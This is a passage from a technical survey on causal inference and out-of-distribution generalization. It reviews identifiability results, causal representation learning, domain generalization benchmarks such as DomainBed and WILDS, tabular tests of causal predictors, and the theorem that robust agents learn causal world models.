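- the distribution of every noise term changes between environments, in sufficiently different ways.

Consider a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$, where $s_2$ is the noise in the effect. Let $p^0$ be the density in the base environment and $p^e$ the density in auxiliary environment $e$. Comparing how the two log-densities change with $x_2$ gives

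$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p^0(x) - \log p^e(x)\big] = \frac{\partial s_2}{\partial x_2} \cdot \frac{d}{d s_2}\big[\log p^0(s_2) - \log p^e(s_2)\big].$$

The first factor on the right depends on the unknown mechanism, but it is the same for both auxiliary environments, so dividing one environment's result by the other's cancels it. The remaining ratio depends only on $s_2$, so it is independent of $X_1$, whereas the corresponding ratio for $X_1$ depends on both noise terms and is not independent of $X_2$. A test of independence can therefore reveal which variable is the effect. With more variables, the algorithm finds one that has no effects, removes it and repeats.

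The theorem also implies that the three environments determine the answers to counterfactual questions. This is compatible with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem because the extra information comes from the assumptions. Montagna and Locatello warn that the conclusion depends heavily on there being no cycles or hidden common causes.

They tested the algorithm only on simulated data, with 3,000 observations per environment. The estimated causal order was incompatible with about 10% of the arrows in graphs with three variables and about 30% in graphs with 20. Methods designed for a single environment did no better than a random order, as expected, because one environment was not enough to reveal the direction of causation in these data. In practice, the hardest condition to meet may be that every noise term must change between environments. For example, the algorithm could not identify the river's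 graph from two regions that differ only in rainfall.

### Recovering causal variables from raw data

The theorem also assumes that someone has already measured the causal variables. A camera records pixels, and variables such as the position of an object or the brightness of a lamp are implicit in them. In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover these variables, and the graph that connects them, from the raw data.

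This is impossible without further assumptions, even if the variables are independent of one another. Suppose that the position $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ both follow a standard normal distribution. Define two new variables,

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal. A program that converts them back into position and brightness and then draws the picture produces exactly the same distribution of images. No number of images can show which pair is the real one, even though changing $u_1$ alone would both move the object and brighten the lamp.

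*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that such alternatives exist for any set of independent variables with a density. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not reliably identify the good models without labels.

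Interventions can resolve this ambiguity. If someone changes the lamp without touching the object, the distribution of only one true variable changes, but the distributions of both $u_1$ and $u_2$ change. A learner that looks for variables that change separately can therefore reject the mixed pair. The images still don't determine the scale of each variable, such as whether brightness runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, or the order of the variables. In linear models, interventions can identify the variables up to scale and order. In nonlinear models, the learner may also recover an unevenly stretched version of each variable, such as the logarithm of brightness. A person still has to work out what each recovered variable means.

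In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) studied how many interventions a linear model needs. The number must grow in proportion to the number of hidden variables if each intervention targets only one, but it needs to grow only logarithmically if each can target many. The main condition is that for any two variables, each is the target of some intervention that doesn't target the other. For example, 13 interventions are enough to distinguish 1,000 variables if each variable is a target of a different set of six. The learner doesn't need to know the targets, but it needs data in which the noise in each variable changes scale by a different factor.

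Lee and colleagues also prove that their estimates approach the right answer as the sample grows, and they suggest that a natural application is to experiments that alter several genes at once. Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues (2023) had already used a related method on genetic data to predict the combined effects of altering several genes. Good predictions are useful, but they do not show that the method has found the true causal variables, because nobody knows what those are.

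Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested whether causal representation learning methods could recover the true variables from real measurements in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. They used an optical experiment that satisfied the core assumptions of the theory, and they knew the true variables because they controlled them. None of the methods they selected recovered those variables. Most of the methods also failed on data from a simpler simulation, so the complexity of real measurements cannot be the only reason for the failures.

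## Do causal methods predict better in new environments?

Causal methods provably predict well under particular kinds of shift. To test how much this helps in practice, researchers have trained causal and conventional methods on the same data and compared their predictions in environments left out of training. Conventional methods did as well or better in most of these comparisons.

### DomainBed

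Domain generalization is the task of training a model on data from several environments to predict in a new one, from which it had no training data. By 2020 there were many methods, but researchers had tested them with different datasets, networks and amounts of tuning, so the reported improvements were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built a common test, DomainBed, which they described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021).

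DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Two, including Colored MNIST, are altered versions of MNIST. The others include PACS, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita, which uses camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out. They compared 14 algorithms, among them invariant risk minimization (IRM), risk extrapolation (V-REx), group DRO and ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the pooled data. When they tuned ERM carefully, no other method systematically outperformed it.

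*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports more recent figures for PACS. ERM averages 83.8% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for IRM and 83.5% for CORAL, which aligns the features of different environments. The gap between IRM and ERM is largest on sketches, where IRM scores 71.1% and ERM 77.1%. Several newer methods reach 85% to 87%.

DomainBed also drew attention to model selection. Every method has settings that someone must choose, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, and the choice can matter more than the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

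- **Training-domain validation:** choose the settings that do best on held-out data from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation:** hold out each training environment in turn, and choose the settings that do best on average in the held-out ones.
- **Test-domain validation:** choose the settings that do best on labelled data from the test environment. This is also called oracle selection, because in real use those labels would not be available.

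Colored MNIST shows why the rule matters. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so either of the first two rules will select settings that let the network use colour, which misleads it in the test environment. When Jalaldoust and Bareinboim used training-domain validation, every earlier method they tested had about 10% accuracy in the test environment. IRM can avoid relying on colour only if the person tuning it has a reason to accept lower accuracy in training.

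### Explanations based on the number of environments

Most of the DomainBed datasets have only a few training environments. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) prove a lower bound on the number of training environments needed to achieve a small error in a new environment, and they attribute the DomainBed results to having too few. Their argument is the counterpart of the earlier calculation, in which five hospitals gave a vacuous bound no matter how many patients each hospital supplied.

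This explains why no method does very well, but not why methods designed for the problem fail to beat a method that makes no allowance for it. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, suggest that the specialized methods can make predictions worse. In their account, any successful predictor must be the best possible one in every training environment, and its features must keep all the information in the input about the stable causes of the label. Most methods instead encourage other properties, such as features with the same distribution in every environment, and may discard some of that information. With few environments, nobody can check whether the benefit of these properties outweighs the lost information.

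Suppose a cow's outline and head are both reliable signs that a picture shows a cow. A penalty that leads the network to ignore the head would barely reduce training performance, but the network would then fail on pictures where only the head is visible. Ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, are less likely to lose such features because different networks tend to keep different ones. Ensembles and related methods that average a network's weights over the course of training are not designed to find causes, but Vuong and colleagues note that they outperform ERM by a large margin.

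### WILDS and a 2026 comparison

DomainBed's environments are partly artificial, since few systems that learn from photographs will have to recognize sketches. In 2021, Koh and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of ten datasets, to test shifts that occur in real applications. In one dataset, Camelyon17, the training images of tissue come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives slide staining as an example of a feature that may work at the first three hospitals but mislead at the fourth. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially in the new environments, and that existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap.

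Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets to compare ERM with eight specialized methods, using the same data splits, tuning procedure and training-domain validation for all. The table gives average accuracy in the new environments for four of their comparisons. The last column is for a model trained on data from the test environment.

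| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in a motor (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialized methods offer only marginal improvements and that none is consistently best. For example, the method that came first on kitchens did worse than ERM on motors. But "marginal" slightly understates the improvement from one method, MOOSA, which had a higher average than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training environments, by 1 to 8 points. MOOSA trains the network on additional tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another. These results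 are evidence that careful comparisons can find some progress, but not that causal methods are responsible for it, because none of the eight methods uses the penalties of IRM or V-REx.

### Testing causal inputs directly

When IRM fails on photographs, it is hard to know whether causal features were unhelpful or IRM didn't find them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by using tabular data in which each input has a meaning, such as age or education, so people can decide which inputs are causes. The paper covers 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each of which divides naturally into environments.

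Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they sorted the inputs for each task:

- **Causal:** the input almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the input.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal inputs, and also those that may affect the target but are uncertain or might be affected by it in return.
- **Anticausal:** the target almost certainly affects the input, and the reverse is hard to argue.
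- **Other:** everything else, which only the full set of inputs includes.

One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the environments. Sex, education, marital status and former smoking count as causal inputs. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure, strokes and health insurance are among the anticausal inputs. Health insurance is included because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

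For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained a range of models, chose their settings using validation data from the training domain, and tested them in the new environment. They trained 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, models given all the inputs had the highest accuracy in both the old and new environments, up to statistical error. The difference varied a lot between tasks. The table shows the approximate range of accuracies in the new environment, from the worst set of inputs to the best. The comparison included a predictor that always gives the most common answer.

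| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 | About 82.5% to 83.5% |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 | About 60% to 80% |

Choosing the wrong inputs therefore cost about one point for diabetes and up to 20 for income.

In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from one environment to another with all the inputs than with only the causal ones, so the causal models did not make up for lower accuracy with greater stability. The fall was smaller with the causal inputs in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital. That model had 5 causal inputs out of 7,491 and predicted the most common outcome for every patient, which may be very stable but is useless to a doctor.

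Most surprisingly, adding anticausal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had anticausal inputs. Models using only the anticausal inputs did no better in the old environment than always predicting the most common answer, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

Automatic methods did no better than the human selection. IRM, V-REx and three related methods did not improve on a standard model with the arguably causal inputs in any of the eight tasks with enough training environments to run them. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) reported a cause in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

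Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in sorting the inputs could explain their results. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Subsets outperformed the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the subsets that did so left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. This doesn't fit the causal account well either, because the skill is clearly a cause of whether the student succeeds.

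### What the tabular results do and don't refute

The worst-case theorem compares predictors over a very large set of possible environments, but Nastl and Hardt tested one new environment per task, which they chose because data were available. An ordinary change of place or population may be far from the worst case. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold for this kind of data.

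One doubtful assumption is that the inputs include all the direct causes. The conservative lists almost certainly leave some out. The arguably causal lists are more complete, and they did much better. Reddy and colleagues give average accuracies for several of the same tasks with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees:

| Inputs | Familiar environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
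| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Most of the loss comes from using the short list. Going from the arguably causal inputs to the full set adds only 0.3 points in new environments. For three of the other four methods tested, the arguably causal set did slightly better than the full set in new environments, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, although these averages are for untuned models. The evidence that a few clear causes are not enough is therefore much stronger than the evidence that non-causal inputs are valuable.

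Another assumption is that the target's mechanism stays the same. Nastl and Hardt give the example of class size, which affected learning in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. They point out that social scientists generally do not expect causal relationships to be universal.

They also offer a simple reason why using every input might work. If environments differ only in how common each combination of inputs is, which is covariate shift for the full set of inputs, the most accurate classifier in one environment is also the most accurate in the others. Leaving out any input, causal or not, can then only lose information.

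### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues explain the results differently. They argue that real datasets nearly always have hidden confounders, and that environments differ because the distribution of those confounders differs. Even the relation between the target and its measured causes then changes between environments, and extra inputs help because they contain information about the hidden confounders.

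They illustrate this with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose three towns record how many hours a week people exercise and how they score on a fitness test. Everyone within a town is about the same age, but the towns differ, and in these towns older people exercise more. Nobody has recorded age. If $X$ is a person's hours of exercise and $m$ is the town's average, let the score be

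$$Y = 62 + X - 2m.$$

Within each town, an extra hour adds one point. But if the towns average 2, 4 and 6 hours, their average scores are 60, 58 and 56. If the variance of hours within each town is 1, a regression on the pooled data gives a slope of −0.45 points per hour.

In a fourth town, which averages 10 hours, someone who exercises for 11 hours will score 53 and someone who exercises for 9 will score 51. The pooled formula predicts 54.8 for the first person and 55.7 for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order. In a similar example, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, V-REx and group DRO make the same mistake as ERM. No single formula based on $X$ alone is right in every town, but a model that also receives the town's average can learn the correct formula, because it can infer the missing age from the average. In the new town, the model needs only the residents' hours of exercise,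 not labels.

The explanation is plausible, and in simulations adding inputs that depended on the hidden confounder did reduce the error. The evidence from real data is weaker. Reddy and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, to estimate the shifts in eight of the tabular tasks. For predicting who receives food stamps, they report 0.108 for covariate shift, 0.030 for label shift and 2.118 for concept shift. The last figure is the information that the environment $E$ adds about the target $Y$ once the inputs $X$ are known. It cannot be right, because a yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information. The quantities must also satisfy

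$$I(Y;E \mid X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E \mid Y) - I(X;E).$$

Their other estimates for food stamps give a right-hand side of $0.030 + 0.126 - 0.108 = 0.048$. Seven of the eight figures for concept shift have the same problem.

Even accurate estimates could not identify the cause of a shift. A change in a hidden confounder would produce every kind of shift together, but so could differences between states in their populations and their rules for who qualifies for food stamps. The practical advice is similar in both cases, because a model needs information about the particular environment and not just a formula that is the same everywhere.

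### Can the benchmarks detect robustness?

Another reply is that the benchmarks penalize shortcuts too little. When researchers test many models on one of these datasets, the models that are more accurate in familiar environments are usually more accurate in new ones too. This pattern is called accuracy on the line, because the models fall close to a line on a graph of one accuracy against the other. People often take it as evidence that spurious correlations do little harm in practice.

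Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a dataset cannot test for reliance on shortcuts if classifiers with higher accuracy in training also have higher accuracy in the new environment. Suppose one classifier recognizes cows by the background and is right 95% of the time in training, while another uses shape and is right 90% of the time everywhere. If the background still matches the animal in 92% of the new photographs, the first classifier is more accurate in both environments, so a benchmark meant to expose the shortcut rewards it. If the background matches in only 60% of the new photographs, the second classifier is more accurate there, and higher accuracy in training goes with lower accuracy in the new environment.

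They derive conditions under which a shift will reveal that a model relies on spurious features. According to an earlier version of the work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new environment or become sufficiently less informative. They prove that when the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears, meaning that models with higher accuracy in the training environment no longer tend to have higher accuracy in the new one. One can therefore test a shift by training many models and checking whether the two accuracies rise together.

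They applied this test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and most of the datasets failed. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of public comments on news sites, does contain harmful spurious correlations. It also describes a model that learned to recognize a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The final version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, for future benchmarks.

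*Spawrious* (2023) had criticized particular datasets on similar grounds. In FMoW, a WILDS dataset of satellite images, the test images were taken several years after the training images, but nothing reverses the correlations a model might have learned. Apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets were not designed around spurious correlations either.

An average can also hide failures within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the usual pattern reverses. They found such groups across widely used benchmarks, and some of the groups contained more than half of the test set. A search for reversals would probably find some small groups by chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for groups that are so large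 and whose members have something recognizable in common.

This criticism limits what we can learn about spurious correlations from the benchmark results, but the results are still relevant. If natural changes of hospital, state or year rarely reverse a strong correlation, ERM is a sensible default for such changes. Someone who needs protection against the rare reversal, as with the chest tubes, can learn little from an average over datasets that contain no reversals.

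### A few labels from the new environment

The comparisons so far assume that no labels are available from the new environment, but often there are a few. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study how much causal knowledge improves predictions when a few such labels are already available.

They study linear regression with plentiful data from the old distribution and $n_Q$ labelled cases from the new one, $Q$. Causal knowledge enters as a collection $\mathcal{I}$ of candidate sets of inputs, each of which might have a stable relation to the target. For each set $I$, the learner fits a predictor to the old data. Let $\Delta_I$ be the difference in risk under $Q$ between that predictor and the best candidate. The new cases are enough to find the best candidate if every other one has

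$$\Delta_I \gtrsim \frac{\log |\mathcal{I}|}{n_Q},$$

where $|\mathcal{I}|$ is the number of candidates and the symbol $\gtrsim$ means "greater than some constant times". The best candidate's own risk must also be close enough to the lowest possible. The logarithm appears for the same reason as in the bound for ERM.

Their main example has two causes of the target and two effects, each with a noise variance of 1. In the new environment, the causes and one of the effects shift by an amount $t$, while the mechanism of the other effect stays the same. The risks are as follows:

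| Inputs | Risk in the new environment | $t = 0$ | $t = 1.5$ | $t = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable effect | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.33 |

Using all the variables is best until $t$ reaches about 1.22. Beyond that, the best choice is the stable blanket, which adds the reliable effect to the causes, so the causes alone are never the best choice.

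Suppose the learner has narrowed the candidates down to the last two rows. When $t = 3$, their risks differ by 0.83, and $\log 2 / 0.83$ is 0.83. When $t = 1.5$, they differ by 0.083, and the same calculation gives 8.3. The theorem does not specify the constant, so these are not sample sizes, but the smaller shift requires ten times as many labelled cases. With eight candidates instead of two, the requirement triples for the same gap, because $\log 8$ is three times $\log 2$. However large the gap is, the learner also needs a minimum number of new cases that grows with the number of inputs.

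Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases can require far more data, in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$ instead of $1/\Delta$. Kostin and colleagues instead start by discarding candidates that differ too much from a model trained only on the new cases, so that old data cannot make the result much worse. They then combine the remaining candidates, discard those too far from the combination, and repeat.

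They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. With two candidates and fewer than some constant times $1/\Delta$ labelled cases, every algorithm has a fixed chance of an excess risk of at least $\Delta/8$ in some problem of this kind, even with unlimited old data. But when the gap between the candidates is too small to detect, choosing the wrong one causes only a small loss.

These theorems do not require the candidates to come from causal reasoning. Causal knowledge is useful because it can produce a short list that contains a good candidate. Without that knowledge, the learner might have to consider every subset of the inputs.

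Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a physical device with a known causal structure that contains lamps, polarizing filters and sensors. They took 10,000 measurements from each of three environments and tested on an environment with a strong shift. The candidates were the sets of inputs that ICP accepted. The model trained on the pooled old data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and the usual version of ICP, which uses only the inputs common to every accepted set. The new procedure had a low error with few labelled cases, and with more it also beat simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error.

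A second experiment tested predictions of one gene's activity from that of nine others. ICP rejected every set of inputs, probably because many unmeasured genes act as confounders, so all 512 subsets had to be used as candidates. The environments therefore provided no causal knowledge to use for prediction.

### Training on broader data

Developers can also collect data in which a shortcut fails, instead of removing the shortcut from the model. Large models first learn from very broad data, a stage called pretraining, before developers adapt them to particular tasks. CLIP, for example, learned to match images from the internet with their captions, and those images presumably include cows on beaches as well as in pastures. For such a model, a photograph of a cow on a beach may not be out of distribution.

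Vuong and colleagues give conditions for generalization that explain why this can work. One sufficient condition is that the training environments together cover every combination of the stable and spurious features. With unlimited data, a predictor that is optimal in each of those environments is then also optimal in new ones, without any causal penalty. For cows and camels, this means seeing both animals on both backgrounds. Coverage is much harder to achieve with thousands of backgrounds, and a few images that break the usual pairing of animal and background may not be enough, because a network can memorize them.

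Pretrained models do very well on the older benchmarks. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that CLIP has high accuracy on them without any training on the task, and suggests that they are now too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data included similar or identical images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) raises the same concern about leaked test data, and recommends starting from networks pretrained without labels and testing on several new environments. A high score on sketches may therefore mean that the model saw many sketches in pretraining, which is weak evidence of how well it will handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

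Pretrained models still generalize poorly when pretraining has not covered the shift. In tests by Yang and colleagues, misleading objects reduced the accuracy of vision-language models to near chance. Kostin and colleagues used CLIP's features to estimate a lamp's brightness from photographs, training on three camera settings. In a new setting, ERM, IRM and group DRO all had high errors and produced almost the same model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applied seven domain generalization techniques to the features of pretrained language models. They changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, when the gap to be closed was 8.4 points. Pretraining and causal methods are therefore not simply substitutes. A pretrained model's features may mix stable and unstable information so thoroughly that a later penalty cannot separate them.

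### When each approach wins

ERM on all the inputs is the best starting point when new environments preserve most of the correlations in the training data, or when the changes are small and spread over many features. Zhou and colleagues, who studied when models can learn to ignore spurious correlations, consider the DomainBed benchmark an example of the second case.

Invariance methods have a clear advantage when a few strong correlations change drastically and the training environments already differ in those correlations. For example, IRM is far more accurate than ERM on Colored MNIST, and *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) lists a slightly higher accuracy than IRM's for the newer method Fishr, at 68.8%. The advantage shrinks quickly under milder conditions. In a different version of the test, Zhou and colleagues found that IRM reached 72% and ERM 69% with 500 training images, but 91% and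 90% with 2,000. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and found that domain generalization methods did significantly better than ERM only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

Showing a network directly what to ignore can work better than searching for invariance. *Invariance Pair Guidance* describes a test in which every training picture of a waterbird has a water background and every picture of a landbird has a land background, so the pictures alone don't show whether the label depends on the bird or the background. After the researchers added a small number of paired examples showing what to ignore, the network's accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, was 86.3%, compared with 56.7% for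 the best competing method.

If labels from the new environment are available, a learner can use them to choose between causal and conventional predictors, provided the difference between them is large enough to detect. Without labels, a purely causal predictor is the safest choice when nobody can limit how the other inputs will change, the important causes have been measured, and the target's own mechanism will stay the same. Nastl and Hardt suggest a task where causal methods may help: using hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia among people outside hospital. These people would not receive the treatments that shaped the records, so a correlation that depended on those treatments could fail or even reverse.

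## Must an agent that adapts to many shifts have learned a causal model?

Benchmark results can't settle whether a robust system must contain a causal model. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent makes good decisions after every shift in a large enough set, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of its environment. If its decisions are optimal, the model is exact. Unlike the "statistical necessity theorem" discussed earlier, the proof derives the causal model from the agent's performance. It assumes nothing about training or architecture.

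### What the theorem states

An agent here is anything that chooses a decision to maximize some utility. For example, a classifier is an agent whose decision is the label it outputs and whose utility is its negative loss. The utility depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. These variables have a causal graph, and each has a probability distribution given its direct causes. They must include all common causes, but the agent may observe only a few of them, or none.

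Each distribution shift is an intervention. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 2 to it or swapping yes and no. A mixture performs one of several local interventions, chosen at random with known probabilities. Someone tells the agent which shift $\sigma$ has occurred, and the agent must decide without practising under the new conditions. Its regret is the utility it loses by not following the best policy for that shift:

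$$\delta_\sigma = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{best policy};\, \sigma] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{agent's policy};\, \sigma].$$

The theorem has two conditions. The decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the utility, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather. There must also be no policy that is optimal under every distribution, because an agent with such a policy could succeed without knowing anything about the environment.

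For almost all environments that meet these conditions, an agent with zero regret under every mixture of local interventions determines the whole causal model of the variables that influence the utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$, the model's probabilities are approximate, and for small $\delta$ their error grows in proportion to $\delta$. The exceptional environments have measure zero. For example, a variable may affect how widely an outcome varies but not the expected utility of any decision, so an agent can safely ignore it.

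Conversely, an agent with the causal model can calculate the best decision under any of these shifts, and a slightly inaccurate model leads to only a little regret.

### Reading the probabilities from the decisions

A small example shows why the theorem is true. It uses probabilities from an example by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. Suppose a field lies beside a river with a gate, and the daily records show:

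| | Field dry | Field flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Gate shut | 35% | 15% |
| Gate open | 5% | 45% |

Each day, an agent guesses whether the field is flooded without seeing the field or the gate. It scores one point for each correct guess.

Suppose someone now fixes the gate shut and tells the agent. If the gate controls the water, the field will be dry on 70% of days, so the agent should guess "dry". But the same records could come from a gate that floodwater pushes open. Fixing that gate shut would leave the field dry on only 40% of days, as before, so the agent should guess "flooded". An agent that knows only the records can't tell which guess is better.

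Suppose that the gate does control the water. An observer who knows the variables and the scoring rule, but not the probabilities, can work them out from the agent's guesses:

1. Tell the agent that the gate is fixed shut. It guesses "dry".
2. Find an intervention that makes the other guess better, such as flooding the field directly.
3. Mix the two, so that the gate is fixed shut with probability $q$ and someone floods the field otherwise. Vary $q$ and note where the guess switches.

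Under the mixture, the field is dry with probability $0.7q$. The best guess is "dry" only when this probability exceeds 1/2, so the agent switches its guess at $q = 5/7$. The observer can calculate from that switching point that the field is dry with probability $\tfrac12 \div \tfrac57 = 0.7$ when the gate is fixed shut.

With the gate fixed open, the agent guesses "flooded", so the second intervention is draining the field. The guess now switches at $q = 5/9$, which implies a 90% chance of flooding and a 10% chance of a dry field. The chance of flooding differs between the two gate settings, so the gate affects the field. If floodwater pushed the gate open instead, both calculations would give a 40% chance of a dry field.

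The general method uses the difference in expected utility between two decisions. Let this difference be $\Delta_\sigma$ under the shift of interest and $\Delta_{\sigma'}$ under the second intervention. At the switching point the two decisions are equally good, so

$$q\,\Delta_\sigma + (1-q)\,\Delta_{\sigma'} = 0.$$

The second intervention fixes everything that affects the utility, so the observer can calculate $\Delta_{\sigma'}$ from the utility function and then solve for $\Delta_\sigma$.

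The observer can also infer from the guesses how often the gate is normally shut, although the score does not depend directly on the gate. If the observer mixes normal operation with draining the field, the guess switches at $q = 5/6$, which implies that the field is normally dry 40% of the time. If the gate is shut with probability $p$, then $0.7p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.4$, so $p = 0.5$. The full proof works backwards in the same way, from the direct causes of the utility to the causes of those causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives this induction as the intuition behind the result.

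### Agents that make mistakes

If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05 points, its guess may switch anywhere between $q = 0.68$ and $q = 0.75$. The observer's estimate of the 70% figure could then be anything from 67% to 74%, which is still accurate enough to show that the gate affects whether the field is dry. But if opening the gate only lowered the chance of a dry field from 70% to 66%, the two estimates could be the same. Richens and Everitt include an arrow only when the error bounds show that the two probabilities differ, so the graph has no false arrows but may lack some weak ones.

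They tested a version of the procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. When the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing the direction of the arrow. They also simulated the agents, using a program that calculated the best decision from the true model and chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the allowed regret. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure tolerates mistakes by the agent, but not that trained systems are robust enough for it to work.

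### How demanding the robustness condition is

Low regret is a stricter requirement than stable accuracy. In the river example, the rainfall formula has an error of 1 whether the gauge works normally or is reversed. But the best formula for each environment has an error of 0.5, because even a reversed gauge is informative to someone who knows it is reversed. The rainfall formula, though causal, therefore has regret in both environments. To meet the theorem's condition, an agent would have to use the gauge differently in each. Similarly, a classifier that is equally accurate at every hospital may not meet the condition.

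The set of shifts is also very large. It includes changes to every variable that influences the utility, even hidden ones, and mixtures of interventions can produce any joint distribution of the variables. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem requires success after every possible change of this kind, but most doctors will face only a few.

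If an agent must be this robust, its training data and built-in assumptions must be enough to determine the causal model. The records of the gate and the field are not enough, so no learning method can guarantee low regret from them alone. This is consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because a policy that works after every intervention contains level-2 information, which level-1 data almost never determine. Richens and Everitt conclude that such transfer problems contain a hidden problem of causal discovery. Unlabelled data from a new environment may help solve it. For example, if someone drains the field and the gate's positions stay the same, this is evidence that floodwater does not move the gate.

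The theorem thus supports a restricted version of the claim that good generalization requires a causal model, but not the separate claim that ordinary training can't produce such a model.

### When nobody announces the shift

The theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed, but in practice agents usually have to find this out for themselves. Richens and Everitt reply that telling the agent only makes the task easier. An agent that can cope without being told could ignore the information, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

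This reply works only for an agent that adapts without retraining after the shift. An agent that can practise for a month each time someone changes the gate could find the better guess by trial and error, without connecting the gate with the field. An observer who collected its guesses from all the environments could still calculate the causal model, but the agent would have learned each part only after the relevant shift, so it need not have had the model beforehand.

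In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must infer what has changed from their own experience. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that situation with different memories in each. If its memories were the same, it would act the same way in both. The agent must therefore be able to tell the two environments apart, but that requires much less than a causal model of either.

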